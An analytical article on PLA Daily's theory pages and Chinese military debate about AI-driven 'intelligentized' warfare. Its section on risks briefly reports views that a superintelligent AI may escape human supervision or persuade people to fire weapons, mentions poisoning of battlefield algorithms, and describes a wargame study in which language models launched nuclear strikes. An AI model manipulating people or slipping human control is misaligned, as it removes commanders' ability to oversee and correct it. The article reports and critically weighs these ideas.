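# PLA Daily and the Chinese Military Debate on Intelligentized Warfare

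## What PLA Daily is and how its military theory pages work

PLA Daily (Jiefangjun Bao, 解放军报) is the official newspaper of China's Central Military Commission (CMC), the Communist Party body, chaired by Xi Jinping, that commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The CMC founded the paper on 1 January 1956. Its Political Work Department, which handles party work and propaganda in the forces, owns and runs it. Most readers are serving personnel. The paper prints news, party documents and essays on military theory. Many of these essays now concern "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争), the form of war that PLA theorists expect once artificial intelligence and autonomous systems are central to fighting.

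The paper's political weight has varied. During the Cultural Revolution, the chief editor was removed in a power struggle and Marshal Lin Biao, then defence minister, took charge. Between 1967 and 1978, the paper published its most important editorials jointly with People's Daily, the party's own newspaper, and the party journal Red Flag. These joint editorials were the party's most authoritative public statements. The theory essays carry much less authority.

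### Mechanized, informatized, intelligentized

The PLA describes its modernization with three terms. Mechanization supplies engines, armour, aircraft and firepower. Informatization (信息化) builds the force around information technology and networks. Intelligentization (智能化) puts AI and autonomy into units, weapons and command. Iida Masafumi (2020) recounts some of the theory behind this scheme in *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト*. A 2013 strategy textbook from the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's main research institute, divided war into matter, energy and information. In mechanized war, an army uses matter and energy to win by destroying people and equipment.

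In *突出主要内容搞好战争设计* ("Designing war by its main contents"), published in PLA Daily, Wang Ke, Bai Guangwei and Yuan Yi (2019) argued that a new form of war begins once weapons technology, the organization of forces and the way of operating have each changed qualitatively, one after another, with weapons technology as the main marker. By that test, they thought war was still entering the advanced stage of its informatized form, with intelligentized features increasingly visible. Hsieh Yu-lin (2020), however, reported in *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示*, an article in a Taiwanese air force journal, that the PLA saw intelligentized war as a fifth generation, after wars of cold weapons, firearms, machines and information. According to Iida's (2022) survey of the PLA debate, *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, whether the change would be revolutionary depended on how far AI developed.

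The boundary between informatized and intelligentized warfare is still unclear. After China's 2019 defence white paper mentioned intelligent warfare, analysts at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) inferred some consensus on preparing for it, but could not tell how far the PLA had worked out how it differed from informatized warfare. In November 2026 some PLA Daily authors were combining the two terms as "informatized and intelligentized war", which avoids the need to distinguish them.

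### From author to reader

Most people who write theory essays work at the National Defense University, the Academy of Military Sciences or the academies of the individual services, and some serve in units. A reader usually cannot tell which, because the bylines on the pages described here include only names, without rank, post or institution. Sometimes the text includes a clue, as when Hu Jian, a contributor in 2019, mentions long experience of running exercises.

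The essays appear on a page called Military Forum (军事论坛), which lists one or two responsible editors and a commercial webmail address at the top. It is harder to tell who else approves an essay, because the printed page credits only its editor and the website only a web editor, with no mention of a reviewer or higher office. Since the Political Work Department runs the paper, an essay must at least satisfy people who answer to the CMC. An outsider can infer that CMC staff found the essay acceptable, but not that the CMC agrees with it.

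PLA Daily usually prints four theory articles each Tuesday and Thursday, according to *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025). Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, read every theory article the newspaper printed in 2023 and counted about 370, of which 132, more than a third, referred to intelligentization or the military use of AI. Four articles every Tuesday and Thursday would make over 400, so some issues ran fewer. Theory articles have also appeared on other days, such as an essay on drone and counter-drone operations on the Military Forum page of Wednesday, 21 July 2021.

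Page 9 of the PLA Daily of 18 May 2021, a Tuesday, is a fair specimen. The editor is Xu Sanfei. A standing banner announces special essays on "studying the military, studying war, studying fighting", and smaller labels mark columns whose names translate roughly as "Pooled Ideas", "Examining the Sword by Lamplight" and "Contending Views". Four signed essays fill the page:

- Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu warn of new challenges in intelligentized operations, under eight headings. They trace the shrinking OODA cycle (observe, orient, decide, act) from about three days in the 1991 Gulf War to three hours in Kosovo, 19 minutes in Afghanistan, ten minutes in Iraq in 2003 and almost nothing in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. They give no source for any of these figures. Their last heading concerns AI as a black box whose risks are hard to control.
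- Li Wei and Liang Xiaoping want AI as an "external brain" for strategic wargames, with a cleverer simulated enemy and with humans leading the assessment.
- Lu Feng and Liu Zhichao discuss how to survive on a battlefield where detection means destruction: hide, disperse, strike first. Their example is the Yugoslav army, which by their account kept over 80 per cent of its strength through 78 days of NATO bombing.
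- Liu Yuanyuan applies dialectical materialism and Mao's writings to command, and does not discuss AI at all.

So AI took up half the page that day, and the other half covered camouflage and Marxist philosophy. Over the years the page has also run a column entirely on the subject, "Perspectives on Intelligentized Warfare" (智能化战争面面观).

The format has barely changed since. On 24 November 2026 the paper's website, 81.cn, posted a Military Forum essay by Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng, *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* ("Understanding how intelligentized war changes cognition"). It describes four shifts, each under a heading of the form "from this to that", including one from the individual brain to a human–machine hybrid and another from predicting a single outcome to weighing probabilities. An essay by Xia Wenxiang and Gao Youbin, *提升智能化条件下战略管理质效* ("Improving strategic management under intelligentized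 conditions"), followed two days later under the same banner as in 2021. Each of its four parts explains why an older way of managing no longer works and ends in a list of measures. Both essays run to very roughly three thousand Chinese characters and have no footnotes, data or worked case. They set out what their authors think ought to happen and include almost nothing about what any unit has built or tried.

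81.cn links to the paper's app and its WeChat and Weibo accounts, and has an archive of printed pages. Other state outlets republish the essays with a source label. On 17 November 2026, for example, People's Daily Online posted PLA Daily's *智能化技术赋能军事理论转化运用* (2026), which is about using AI to put military theory into practice. Copies can make the original source unclear. One PLA Daily report on China National Radio's website is credited to PLA Daily at the top, but the sign-off at the bottom places its two reporters at the radio's own military channel. It is safer to cite the printed page when the archive has it.

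China Military Online, the English-language site, mainly carries news of exercises, ministry statements and official visits. It rarely publishes long theory essays, so English readers mostly rely on foreign translators and analysts to follow the debate on intelligentized warfare. Those translators and analysts disagree about how much weight to give it.

### Who is speaking

"PLA Daily said" can refer to articles with different levels of authority. As a rule of thumb, readers can rank them by who takes responsibility for the words. An unsigned editorial (社论) represents the position of the paper and, through it, of the institution that owns it. An article by the paper's staff commentator (本报评论员) has almost as much authority and usually explains a current line. For other articles, who signed them matters more than the fact that they appeared in PLA Daily.

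News reports need separate handling because their authority depends on whom they quote. Drawing on information from the CMC's Science and Technology Commission and experts at the Academy of Military Sciences, Kang Zizhan and Jia Qilong (2026) reported in late November, in *新版《军语》新词新义折射备战打仗鲜明导向*, that the PLA had begun issuing a new official dictionary of military terms. More than 80 per cent of the content is new or revised since the 2011 edition, and entries such as "saturation attack by unmanned swarms" appear for the first time. The report is decent evidence of an institutional act and a useful check on the theory pages. The expert it quotes says the dictionary suits joint operations under future *informatized* conditions, and the word "intelligentized" does not occur in the report, though anyone who had read only Military Forum that week would have guessed that the newer word was now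 used everywhere. The dictionary itself may well define "intelligentized".

PLA Daily's signed opinion columns are a separate genre from its theory essays, though the two are easy to confuse because one column is called Strong Military Forum (强军论坛). In that column, Zhang Xicheng's (2026) *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* ("Striving to be first on the intelligentized track") compares preparing for intelligentized war to a compulsory exam question that goes to whoever answers fastest. The piece is a short exhortation, and it is blunter about troops than most theory essays. Zhang writes that some units receive new equipment but still plan by old habit, and that smart weapons without shared data or trained people are just ornaments.

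Signed theory essays carry the least authority as statements of policy. The Strategist's *China military watch*, summarizing a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes how the PLA makes doctrine. The party supplies a guiding theory of war, the CMC turns it into strategic guidelines, and the CMC and the Academy of Military Sciences then write operational concepts and doctrine. Official media contribute to this process at a lower level. An essay can therefore be an early sign of an idea gaining official support, a popular version of one already settled, or one officer's opinion, and the page does not indicate which.

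### The 2026 regulations on military theory

Dedicated regulations have governed the military theory work behind such essays since 1 March 2026. Xinhua announced them on 22 January in *Xi signs order to promulgate regulations on military theory work* (2026), but the PLA has not published the full text. Tang (2026), in *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*, pieced the contents together from that announcement, a defence ministry spokesperson's remarks and a series of explanatory articles in Military Forum.

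According to Tang, theory should start from needs. Units report problems in operations and readiness up the chain, and superiors decide which of them call for new theory. Research is then awarded by open competition or assigned directly to the units best placed to do it. Each project goes through initiation, proposal review, implementation, validation and acceptance, with a ledger recording responsibilities and deadlines. Party committees bear overall responsibility. Groups of experts, peers and likely users judge the results, and the "key clients", the bodies that will use a theory, are responsible for applying it. The process responds to a complaint that researchers had been setting their own agendas, chasing quick results and exaggerating them.

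Tang also describes plans for channels to take in independently developed research, and for separate programmes to protect early "prototype" theories that few people yet accept.

This may change very little for the newspaper directly. The release procedures that Xinhua mentioned cover the strategy, plans and annual programmes for developing theory, and the announcement does not mention newspaper essays. The indirect effect could be larger. Many contributors are professional researchers, and if their projects are now assigned from above and formally evaluated, the essays they draw from them will probably follow the assigned topics more closely. Readers could then learn more from the page about what the PLA wants studied, but less about what its officers think unprompted. Nine months in, it is too early to see either change.

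### Is it the main venue?

Writers on the subject often treat PLA Daily as the main venue for the debate. Few outlets match its volume and regularity, and anyone can read it the same morning. But *China Military Science*, the journal of the Academy of Military Sciences, has more depth. It comes out every two months, and its footnoted articles, written for researchers and senior officers, are several times as long. They may contain the full version of an argument that a PLA Daily author compresses into a paragraph.

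The services also have their own newspapers. *People's Navy*, the official naval newspaper, ran a series to help sailors understand intelligent warfare. One article in the series, *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang Long, 2024), rejects both contempt for military AI and the belief that it can do anything. The director of the US Naval War College's China Maritime Studies Institute, which translated the article, calls *People's Navy* an authoritative Navy journal. It may be the better source on naval questions, though it represents only one service, while PLA Daily represents the commission over all of them. *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, also prints military essays and reaches party officials who would seldom read an army newspaper.

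Technical journals use another format. *智能化战争的攻防问题与发展动向* (Tong Shouwei and Huang Shuhai, 2024), a study of attack and defence in intelligentized war, runs to seven pages in a defence technology journal and includes an abstract and an address at an engineering institute in Chongqing. PLA Daily bylines give no such address. The journal format does not guarantee distance from politics, however. *强军利器的人工智能技术* (Sun Bolin, 2026), a six-page survey of military AI in an automation journal, opens by quoting Xi.

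PLA Daily can fairly be called the debate's main venue if that means the busiest open one, with the widest military readership. The most detailed arguments are in the journals, and the most authoritative texts are mostly not public.

### How much disagreement the page allows

Articles on the theory pages disagree quite a lot on some subjects. In Military Forum on 20 June 2019, on the same page as Wang, Bai and Yuan, Yang Yaohui described a new kind of combat system in which an all-embracing network flattens the chain of command, a "cloud brain" gives commanders moves they had not thought of, as AlphaGo did in the game of Go, and information lifts nearly all of the fog of war. In a nearby article, Hu Jian asked why new theories fail in exercises. Hu answered that the PLA had uncritically adopted ideas from other countries' high-tech wars, though it had never fought a typical mechanized war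 and was still moving from mechanization to informatization. Hu called some of the resulting work academic "garbage". Soldiers from the opposing force in brigade exercises also told Hu that losing their command post would not lose them the battle, because battalions and smaller units could coordinate among themselves. This is a problem for any theory in which victory comes from knocking out a few key nodes. Hu does not mention Yang, so readers have to notice the disagreement themselves.

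Other disagreements are direct. Among the 2023 articles, Takagi found some authors who expected AI to eventually dominate battlefield decisions and probably outdo most commanders, and others who thought it could approach human intelligence but not surpass it in the foreseeable future. PLA Daily also publishes warnings. An essay on the hazards of AI in war, on the Military Forum page of 7 May 2020, describes an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which the systems are unreliable but no great power dares to fall behind.

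The criticism has limits. Hu Jian blames "certain" theories and Zhang Xicheng "some" units, and neither names a commander or a programme. None of the critics disputes the party's command of the army or suggests that the PLA might do without intelligentization. Zhang writes that on intelligentization there is no choice but to strive to be first.

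## How its writers think AI will change war

PLA Daily published articles about an AI-driven military revolution before the party leadership had adopted the idea. Pang Hongliang wrote one in January 2016, two months before the computer program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In November 2014, the US Defense Department had announced its "Third Offset Strategy", a plan to preserve the American military lead with autonomous systems and other new technology. The American analyst Elsa Kania later drew English-speaking readers' attention to the early PLA Daily articles.

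Official texts caught up in 2017. In July, the national AI development plan asked for AI to support command decisions, wargaming and defence equipment. In October, Xi's report to the 19th Party Congress told the PLA to speed up military intelligentization. (Takagi is mistaken in writing that the 2017 congress did not mention the concept.)

After that, writers had less need to argue that a revolution was coming and could discuss how it would work. In October 2018, Lu Zhisheng wrote about cooperation between humans and machines. In January 2019, Li Minghai wrote about the winning mechanisms (制胜机理) of intelligentized war, a term for the causes of victory in a given form of war. The defence white paper of July 2019 still said only that intelligent warfare was on the horizon.

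The essays have since followed the leadership, at least in wording. In his report to the 2022 congress, Xi used "intelligentization" three times and told the PLA to study "informatized and intelligentized warfare", a double term that some PLA Daily authors now use. In July 2026 Xi called for an "intelligent military system". That November, *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* (Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng, 2026) described how an operational system becomes intelligentized. The match may be a coincidence, since PLA authors have written about "systems" for many years. Appearing first in print does not show influence either, because Pang may have drawn on the same internal research, or the same American documents, as Xi's drafters.

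### What writers expected in 2023

In the year after the 2022 congress, the paper's writers discussed decision-making more than any other use of AI, according to Takagi's survey. Of the 132 articles that referred to intelligentization or military AI, 40 discussed decision-making, 27 unmanned weapons, 14 cognitive domain operations (认知域作战, meant to change what people perceive, believe and decide) and 10 situational awareness. These groups cover at most 91 articles. Others dealt with training, logistics or weapons development, and some presumably mentioned AI only in passing. The counts measure only attention, since an article counts the same whether its author has tested a system or just imagined one.

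Some writers expected AI to enter command in three phases:

- AI improves human decisions. A commander analysing a mission asks a language model, trained on past wars, which of them were similar.
- AI drafts the plans. The commander enters general guidance, and the model produces reconnaissance plans, fire plans or a whole operational plan.
- AI works from planning through to combat and dominates decisions on the battlefield.

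Writers cited exam results to argue that the last phase was likely. AI had outscored 90 per cent of candidates in the US bar exam and 99 per cent in a biology olympiad, so they reasoned that it had a good chance of surpassing most commanders. They also inferred that AI could predict future wars without learning from human experience of war, because AlphaZero had beaten AlphaGo after learning only from games against itself.

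The exams mostly tested knowledge that people had already written down. The Go analogy has a bigger problem. A program can learn Go by playing millions of games against itself because the rules are complete and every game has a clear result. Nobody has a simulator that captures war this way, and a program trained on a flawed one gets good at beating the simulator. AI has become far more capable since 2023, but the analogy still has this problem.

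ChatGPT, released in late 2022, appears in many of these articles. Writers wanted models like it to extract intelligence from open sources, help commanders analyse data, pass training experience between units, generate exercises and write control code for robots that make weapons. They also listed limits, saying that ChatGPT predicts the next word from its training data, cannot recognize its own errors or learn in real time, and gives random answers on military matters that the data does not cover. The point about real-time learning is now partly out of date, since models can look up current information and act through other software.

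Writers who knew these limits still expected a great deal from AI. They argued that a large enough model with enough data could develop abilities nobody had designed, and that new forms of war could make old problems disappear. One example they used was London in the early 20th century, where the manure of 300,000 horses seemed an insoluble problem until cars replaced carriages. Cars did solve that problem, but the example doesn't show which military problems will also disappear. Enemy deception, for example, has remained a problem through every change of technology so far.

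### Winning by speed

The argument for most of these uses is that speed gives an advantage in battle. Each side repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts (the OODA cycle), and the faster side can act while its enemy is still responding to the previous move.

Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng (2020), in *打造未来作战优势链路* ("Building a superior operational chain for the future"), explain how AI would speed up the cycle. Satellites, drones and undersea and electronic sensors gather data across the battlefield, and machines take over most of the work of cleaning it and recognizing targets. Large computers then connect data that arrived separately and forecast what will happen. Learning algorithms find relationships that a planner could not work out by logic, and they improve through repeated simulated battles until they can help plan real ones. The system then loads plans into the weapons, which recognize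 moving targets and correct their own aim. If this works, the enemy never gets past observing and orienting.

On the same page, Zhao Guolin, Liang Nianfeng and Zhou Guangtao give one of the more concrete examples of AI sensing, a way to look for an enemy that is hard to find because it has switched off its radars and radios. AI would learn the normal pattern of FM radio, television and satellite signals in an area, then look for anomalies that might reveal a silent or stealthy intruder.

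Li and Zhao call intelligence superiority (制智权) the key support for the whole chain. The term, modelled on control of the air and control of the sea, means an advantage over the enemy in data, computing power and algorithms. They do not make clear whether this superiority makes the cycle faster or a faster cycle brings superiority. They also give no sign by which a commander could tell who had it, comparable to seeing which side's aircraft can fly freely in the case of air superiority.

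The figures that Li Shihua and colleagues published in May 2021 look like evidence for the argument:

| War | Claimed length of cycle | Times faster than previous war |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | about 3 days | – |
| Kosovo, 1999 | about 3 hours | 24 |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes | 9.5 |
| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes | 1.9 |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | nearly real time | no figure |

Even if the figures are right, they don't show that AI shortened the cycle. By 2003 it was already 432 times faster than in 1991, and the breakthroughs in deep learning came only in the 2010s. Better communications, satellite navigation and precision weapons, which the PLA would call informatization, are a more likely explanation. In Nagorno-Karabakh, some drones could strike immediately because they carried both a camera and a missile.

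The series may also compare different tasks. Three days is roughly how long coalition planners needed in 1991 to prepare one day's air strikes, while ten minutes sounds more like the time it takes to hit a target that someone has already found.

A short cycle does not decide a war either. By Lu Feng and Liu Zhichao's account, the Yugoslav army survived the Kosovo bombing largely intact, although NATO's cycle was supposedly three hours. In Afghanistan, the Taliban faced the 19-minute cycle and still retook Kabul, three months after the article appeared.

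A better algorithm does little to reduce a weapon's travel time, which is part of any attack cycle. In *关注火力精打作战新趋势*, a 2021 essay on precision strike, Hao Fei, Shao Huiwen and Wang Lili argue for hypersonic missiles partly for this reason. They also want to turn the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to assessing the damage, into a "kill web" in which many sensors and weapons work together and regroup as needed. People would still decide whether, when and how to strike.

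### Swarms and mixed teams

The articles on unmanned weapons in Takagi's survey start from the advantages of having no crew. Machines do not need sleep, do not panic and can stay in deep water or at high altitude for long periods. Each machine in a swarm may be weak, but the machines interact like birds in a flock, and the writers expect the group to develop a collective intelligence that no single machine has. One of their more ambitious ideas is to control the deep sea with groups of autonomous vessels and attack a stronger surface fleet from below.

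Yang Kai and Gao Qinglong (2021) also discuss cost in *矛与盾的角力与争锋* ("The contest of spear and shield"). They put the price of an American Predator drone at about $3 million and that of an F-22 fighter at about $123 million, or 41 times as much. This comparison is misleadingly favorable to the drone, because a Predator cannot do an F-22's job. They argue more convincingly that a defender may not know where drones will come from or what their mission is, and needs radars, interceptors and electronic warfare units to stop them.

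Yang and Gao write as much about defending against swarms as about attacking with them. Defenders can attack the ship or aircraft that launches a swarm, cut the swarm's communications or send a swarm of their own. Cutting communications gives the attacker a reason to build machines that need fewer orders, which raises the fear of losing control of them.

Yang and Gao expect teams of crewed and uncrewed systems to remain the most effective for a fairly long time, with people judging the course of the battle and machines taking more of the danger. Some of the 2023 writers agreed and added that future wars would include irregular fighting with low-tech weapons, so uncrewed forces would have to work closely with crewed ones.

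### Influencing people

The same reasoning applies to cognitive domain operations, which aim to change values, public opinion or behaviour. In the articles Takagi read, information is a kind of ammunition and data analysis is how to aim it. An operator studies what a group reads, buys and shares, much as an advertiser does, to work out which messages will affect it. AI then helps write disinformation, make deepfakes and get recommendation algorithms to show both to the right people.

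Trying to influence how an enemy thinks is much older than AI. In February 2020, on the same page as Li and Zhao's article, Kuang Dong discussed how to mislead enemy commanders, break their troops' morale and frighten their public, drawing largely on classical maxims and leaving out AI. AI makes such messages cheaper to produce and allows finer targeting, but Takagi's summary contains no measurements of whether they change anyone's mind. There is even less support for brain-computer interfaces. Writers list them among the new technologies of the intelligent age, but Takagi reports no explanation of how anyone would use one against an enemy.

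### Training, people and civilian technology

PLA Daily comes closest to describing AI in use when it covers training. *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战* (Zhang Kejin, Li Bingfeng and Mao Zhipeng, 2026), a news report of 16 October, reports on a visit to a Rocket Force brigade that had used AI to upgrade its simulator. Soldiers had complained that the old simulator felt like a video game. The new one maps real troops and equipment into a virtual battlefield, where they face a simulated enemy called an "intelligent blue force".

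In the exercise the reporters watched, an unidentified aircraft approached at an altitude of 1,000 metres. The crew tried to jam it, but the directing staff announced that the jamming had failed, and the aircraft closed from five kilometres to one. Afterwards, the brigade used software to identify which teams had reacted slowly or coordinated badly, which it had previously judged partly by impression.

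AI mainly played the enemy and helped with the scoring here, while a human commander assessed the threat and gave the orders. The report does not name the software or compare results before and after the upgrade, and reporters from the military's own newspaper were unlikely to write up a failure. The report is still better evidence that at least one unit has such a system than a theory essay would be.

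In May 2021, Li Wei and Liang Xiaoping proposed a simulated enemy for wargames that would model a strategic opponent across many fields at once. It would err on the side of overestimating the enemy and underestimating the PLA.

All this increases the demand for skilled people. Zhang Xicheng wants personnel who understand both algorithms and tactics, and Xia Wenxiang and Gao Youbin want a training system that combines military strategy with AI. Neither essay mentions how many such people the PLA has or needs.

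The PLA also lacks civilian technology it needs. China's policy of military-civil fusion (军民融合), which the 2017 AI plan included, is meant to let the armed forces and the civilian economy share technology, people and facilities. Xia and Gao do not name the policy, but they also call for coordinating military and civilian resources. Kong Rui, Chen Xiaoqian and Sun Penghao (2026), in *把握军事智能体建设规律*, add that China must control the core technology itself, from chip design to basic software, and have substitutes ready. Using civilian technology conflicts with that control wherever the best civilian tools depend on foreign chips. Some writers also warned in 2023 that methods that succeed on civilian data may do badly on messy military data.

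### Other countries' wars

PLA writers borrow much of their evidence and some of their vocabulary from the United States. The OODA cycle comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. Hao and colleagues cite the discovery of Osama bin Laden in 2011 as a success for big-data analysis, although most accounts attribute it mainly to the CIA's long effort to trace a courier.

Yang and Gao describe how Azerbaijan used reconnaissance, strike and suicide drones against Armenian air defences and ground troops in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, and how Armenia responded with its own drones and portable missiles. They also describe how Israeli drones tricked Syrian forces in the Bekaa Valley in 1982 into switching on their radars so that missiles could home in on them. Israel managed this without modern AI, which weakens any claim that the similar drone victories of 2020 marked the arrival of intelligentized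 war. Both cases involved careful preparation and several kinds of force working together, which is the lesson Yang and Gao draw from 1982.

The 2026 essays are much vaguer, so readers cannot check their lessons against particular wars. Zhang Xicheng writes that "several" recent conflicts have begun to show the power of intelligentization, but names none of them. The essays by Kong, Sheng and their colleagues and by Xia and Gao do not name any war either, not even the one in Ukraine, where both sides have used drones on a huge scale. The writers may be politically cautious about Russia, or they may want to state general laws.

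### The argument in late 2026

PLA Daily published two articles in October 2026 that start from nearly opposite positions. *军规先于算法* ("Military rules come before algorithms"), posted on 1 October, opens by arguing that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war only alongside changes in organization, tactics and command. *把握军事智能化发展时与势*, on the trend towards military intelligentization, posted on 24 October, opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that new technology forces changes in fighting, often against commanders' will.

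The writers have also become more careful in arguing for speed. In 2020, Li and Zhao wanted data from everywhere. By November 2026, Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng saw too much data as the main problem and wanted AI to filter it. They also advised commanders to stop looking for the best plan, because it keeps changing during a fight. Instead, they said, a commander should have AI list the options with their odds and drawbacks, then choose the most adaptable one. This is more modest than the earlier hope of lifting nearly all the fog of war, though it still depends on AI estimating the odds correctly.

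Sheng and colleagues focus on how quickly a force learns rather than how quickly it decides. An intelligentized system would keep updating its algorithms with data from the fighting, whereas older systems went to war with more or less fixed abilities. A long war would therefore favour whichever side improved faster. Commanders would set rules in advance, and many small "micro-decision centres" would act within them without waiting for orders. The idea assumes that networks and computers survive long enough to keep learning, and Sheng and colleagues warn that a failure in one node could spread through the system.

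They expect the change to come in stages. AI first improves separate parts of a force while its structure stays the same. Once the use of AI passes a threshold, the force reorganizes around it, with flatter command and partial autonomy. In the final stage, the system learns and adapts largely by itself, under human rules and supervision. Sheng and colleagues do not say which stage the PLA has reached. The Rocket Force simulator, an existing training system with AI added, fits the first stage.

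## Human control and the risks of military AI in the paper

For years, PLA Daily has published warnings about military AI alongside enthusiastic articles. To address the risks, its writers usually propose that a human commander make the final decision and bear responsibility for it.

### Five risks

Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei's essay *管控好智能化风险* ("Controlling the risks of intelligentization", 7 May 2020) describes the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma and lists five kinds of risk.

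In the paper, the arms race is called "competitive risk" because states that fear falling behind will adopt AI before it is reliable. The race may not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be safer if neither raced. If an unreliable system endangers its owner more than it helps, a state that trusted its rival to hold back would want to hold back too, and reassurance might stop the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would cheat on an agreement, so only an enforceable one would help.

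Military AI risks being unreliable because battlefield conditions change quickly and AI systems from several sides interact in ways that make failures more likely. The enemy also tries to cause failures, for example by feeding "poisoned" data to an algorithm.

In discussing autonomy risk, Xu and Yang imagine a war in which AI locks on to targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers as soon as fighting starts, then designs fast, precise strikes. The other side would have very little time to respond, so each side would have a reason to strike first. They fear that human supervision will weaken or disappear in such a war, and that an automated misjudgement at the strategic level would be catastrophic. But keeping a human in charge would not remove the pressure to strike first, because a leader with a few minutes to decide would feel it too.

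Diversification risk comes from the growing variety of weapons, including converted civilian devices. Xu and Yang argue that cheap swarms and low casualties make it easier to start a war, although other PLA Daily writers see both as advantages. Uncrewed submarines, aircraft and software can also make scouting and attacking hard to tell apart, so an enemy may mistake one for the other.

The essay's last category is proliferation risk. AI is mostly software and improves through commercial use, which makes it hard to track and easier for terrorists to get. Despite its title, the essay proposes no way to control these risks.

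### Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng on AGI

Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University considered a more distant technology, artificial general intelligence (AGI), in *AGI带来的战争思考* ("Reflections on the war that AGI brings"), published in Military Forum on 21 January 2025. AGI means AI that is about as capable as people. Hu, a major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system.

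Rong and Hu expect AGI to speed up science, with disruptive results for war, and they reject the view that AI only improves existing weapons. Much of the article consists of questions, several of which they leave open.

Rong and Hu doubt that AGI would end war, though they accept that it could prevent many errors. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars begin when states misjudge each other's strength or will, so better predictions might prevent them. But some wars do not start from miscalculation. AGI is also opaque, and nobody has experience of using it in war, so it would add a new kind of fog of war. Leaders who trust its forecasts may become overconfident and gamble. If AGI favours the attacker, the best defence is to strike first, which resembles Xu and Yang's argument about pre-emption.

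The hope that better forecasts will prevent wars also depends on both sides believing roughly the same forecast, but rival states would be using different systems and different secret data.

Rong and Hu also ask whether AGI could become the ultimate deterrent, as nuclear weapons did under mutually assured destruction. They think a state would struggle to assess a rival's AGI and could easily overestimate it. They also argue that AGI would deter much less if it were not allowed to fire weapons, but that allowing it to fire would hand decisions about life and death to a machine. The first claim is doubtful, because nuclear weapons deter even though a person has to order their use. Human approval weakens a threat mainly when the enemy thinks it can strike before the order goes out.

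PLA Daily illustrates the danger of military AI with wargames at "Cornell University" in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, even from a neutral position. Researchers at Stanford and other American universities published the study in 2024, and Cornell only hosted the preprint. In the study, the models rarely launched nuclear attacks.

Rong and Hu cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying he has never seen a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one. Hinton usually allows one exception, a mother and her baby. They add that some researchers think people may be unable to supervise a superintelligent system. Human approval of each shot might not be enough either. Drawing on the writer Yuval Noah Harari, Rong and Hu suggest that a machine fluent in language would not need to fire a weapon itself, because it could get people to do so.

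Rong and Hu still conclude that AI must stay under human control. They think that war depends on "human nature", which comes from culture, history, behaviour and values, and that AI cannot fully copy it, so people cannot leave ethical and political decisions to AI. They add that AI will always have biases and need oversight because people train it. These are reasons for humans to keep control, but they do not show that humans could control something more intelligent than themselves, which was the question Hinton's remark raised. Rong and Hu want the PLA to embrace AGI boldly but carefully and to guard against a surprise attack by an enemy that has it. They do not suggest slowing down.

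### The commander's final authority

An article published three weeks earlier, on 31 December 2024, dealt with more ordinary systems and expressed more confidence in human control. According to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, it described AI as lacking self-awareness, often unoriginal and unable to take responsibility for its decisions. It favoured an arrangement in which "humans plan and AI executes", and also proposed that machines analyse data and suggest actions while commanders make the final decisions.

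In the first arrangement, people may finish their work before the machine acts, while in the second the machine finishes before a person decides. A force can combine the two, but it still has to decide who checks a target that appears while the machine is executing the plan. According to the article, even autonomous missile defences typically rely on human operators for final decisions. Some of these systems also have automatic modes, because there may be only seconds to respond to an incoming missile.

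*China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) measures how often PLA Daily articles assign final authority to commanders. Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University, collected more than 145,000 articles published from January 2018 to June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control. Lim then searched the full texts for phrases such as "the commander decides" and "humans bear final responsibility".

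| | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Articles asserting the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3-fold |

Articles linking AI to command also roughly tripled, so the number of articles offering this reassurance grew only slightly faster, if at all. Lim writes that PLA Daily repeats the reassurance whenever it discusses AI and command. The published counts cannot confirm this because they omit the yearly number of articles on AI and command. They do show that writers kept repeating the reassurance as they wrote more about AI.

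The method has other limits, some of which Lim acknowledges. A keyword search counts a passing remark the same as a whole essay, so it shows how often writers use a phrase but not how seriously they argue for it. It can also miss unusual wording. The message is not universal either, since Takagi found writers in 2023 who expected AI to dominate battlefield decisions.

Lim finds that when writers explain why commanders must decide, operational arguments outnumber arguments about party control by well over 20 to one. The writers mostly say that an algorithm cannot bear the risks and responsibilities of war, rather than that commanders embody the party's authority. Lim cautions that the operational language may still serve a political purpose, such as protecting the standing of professional officers.

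This conflicts with a suggestion by some American analysts that China's leaders may want AI to compensate for weak officers. Lim found almost no support for that idea in PLA Daily.

### What "human control" means

Discussions of autonomous weapons usually distinguish three degrees of control. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each strike. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With humans *out of* the loop, it acts without supervision, though a person may have decided to send it. Lim found that PLA Daily writers use these terms and describe commanders delegating limited autonomy while keeping the power to intervene.

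Lim's count of 153 articles does not separate these degrees of human control, because it includes articles in which a human has either the final decision or responsibility for it. A commander can be responsible for a swarm without approving any of its individual attacks, just as they are responsible for soldiers who choose their own targets in a firefight.

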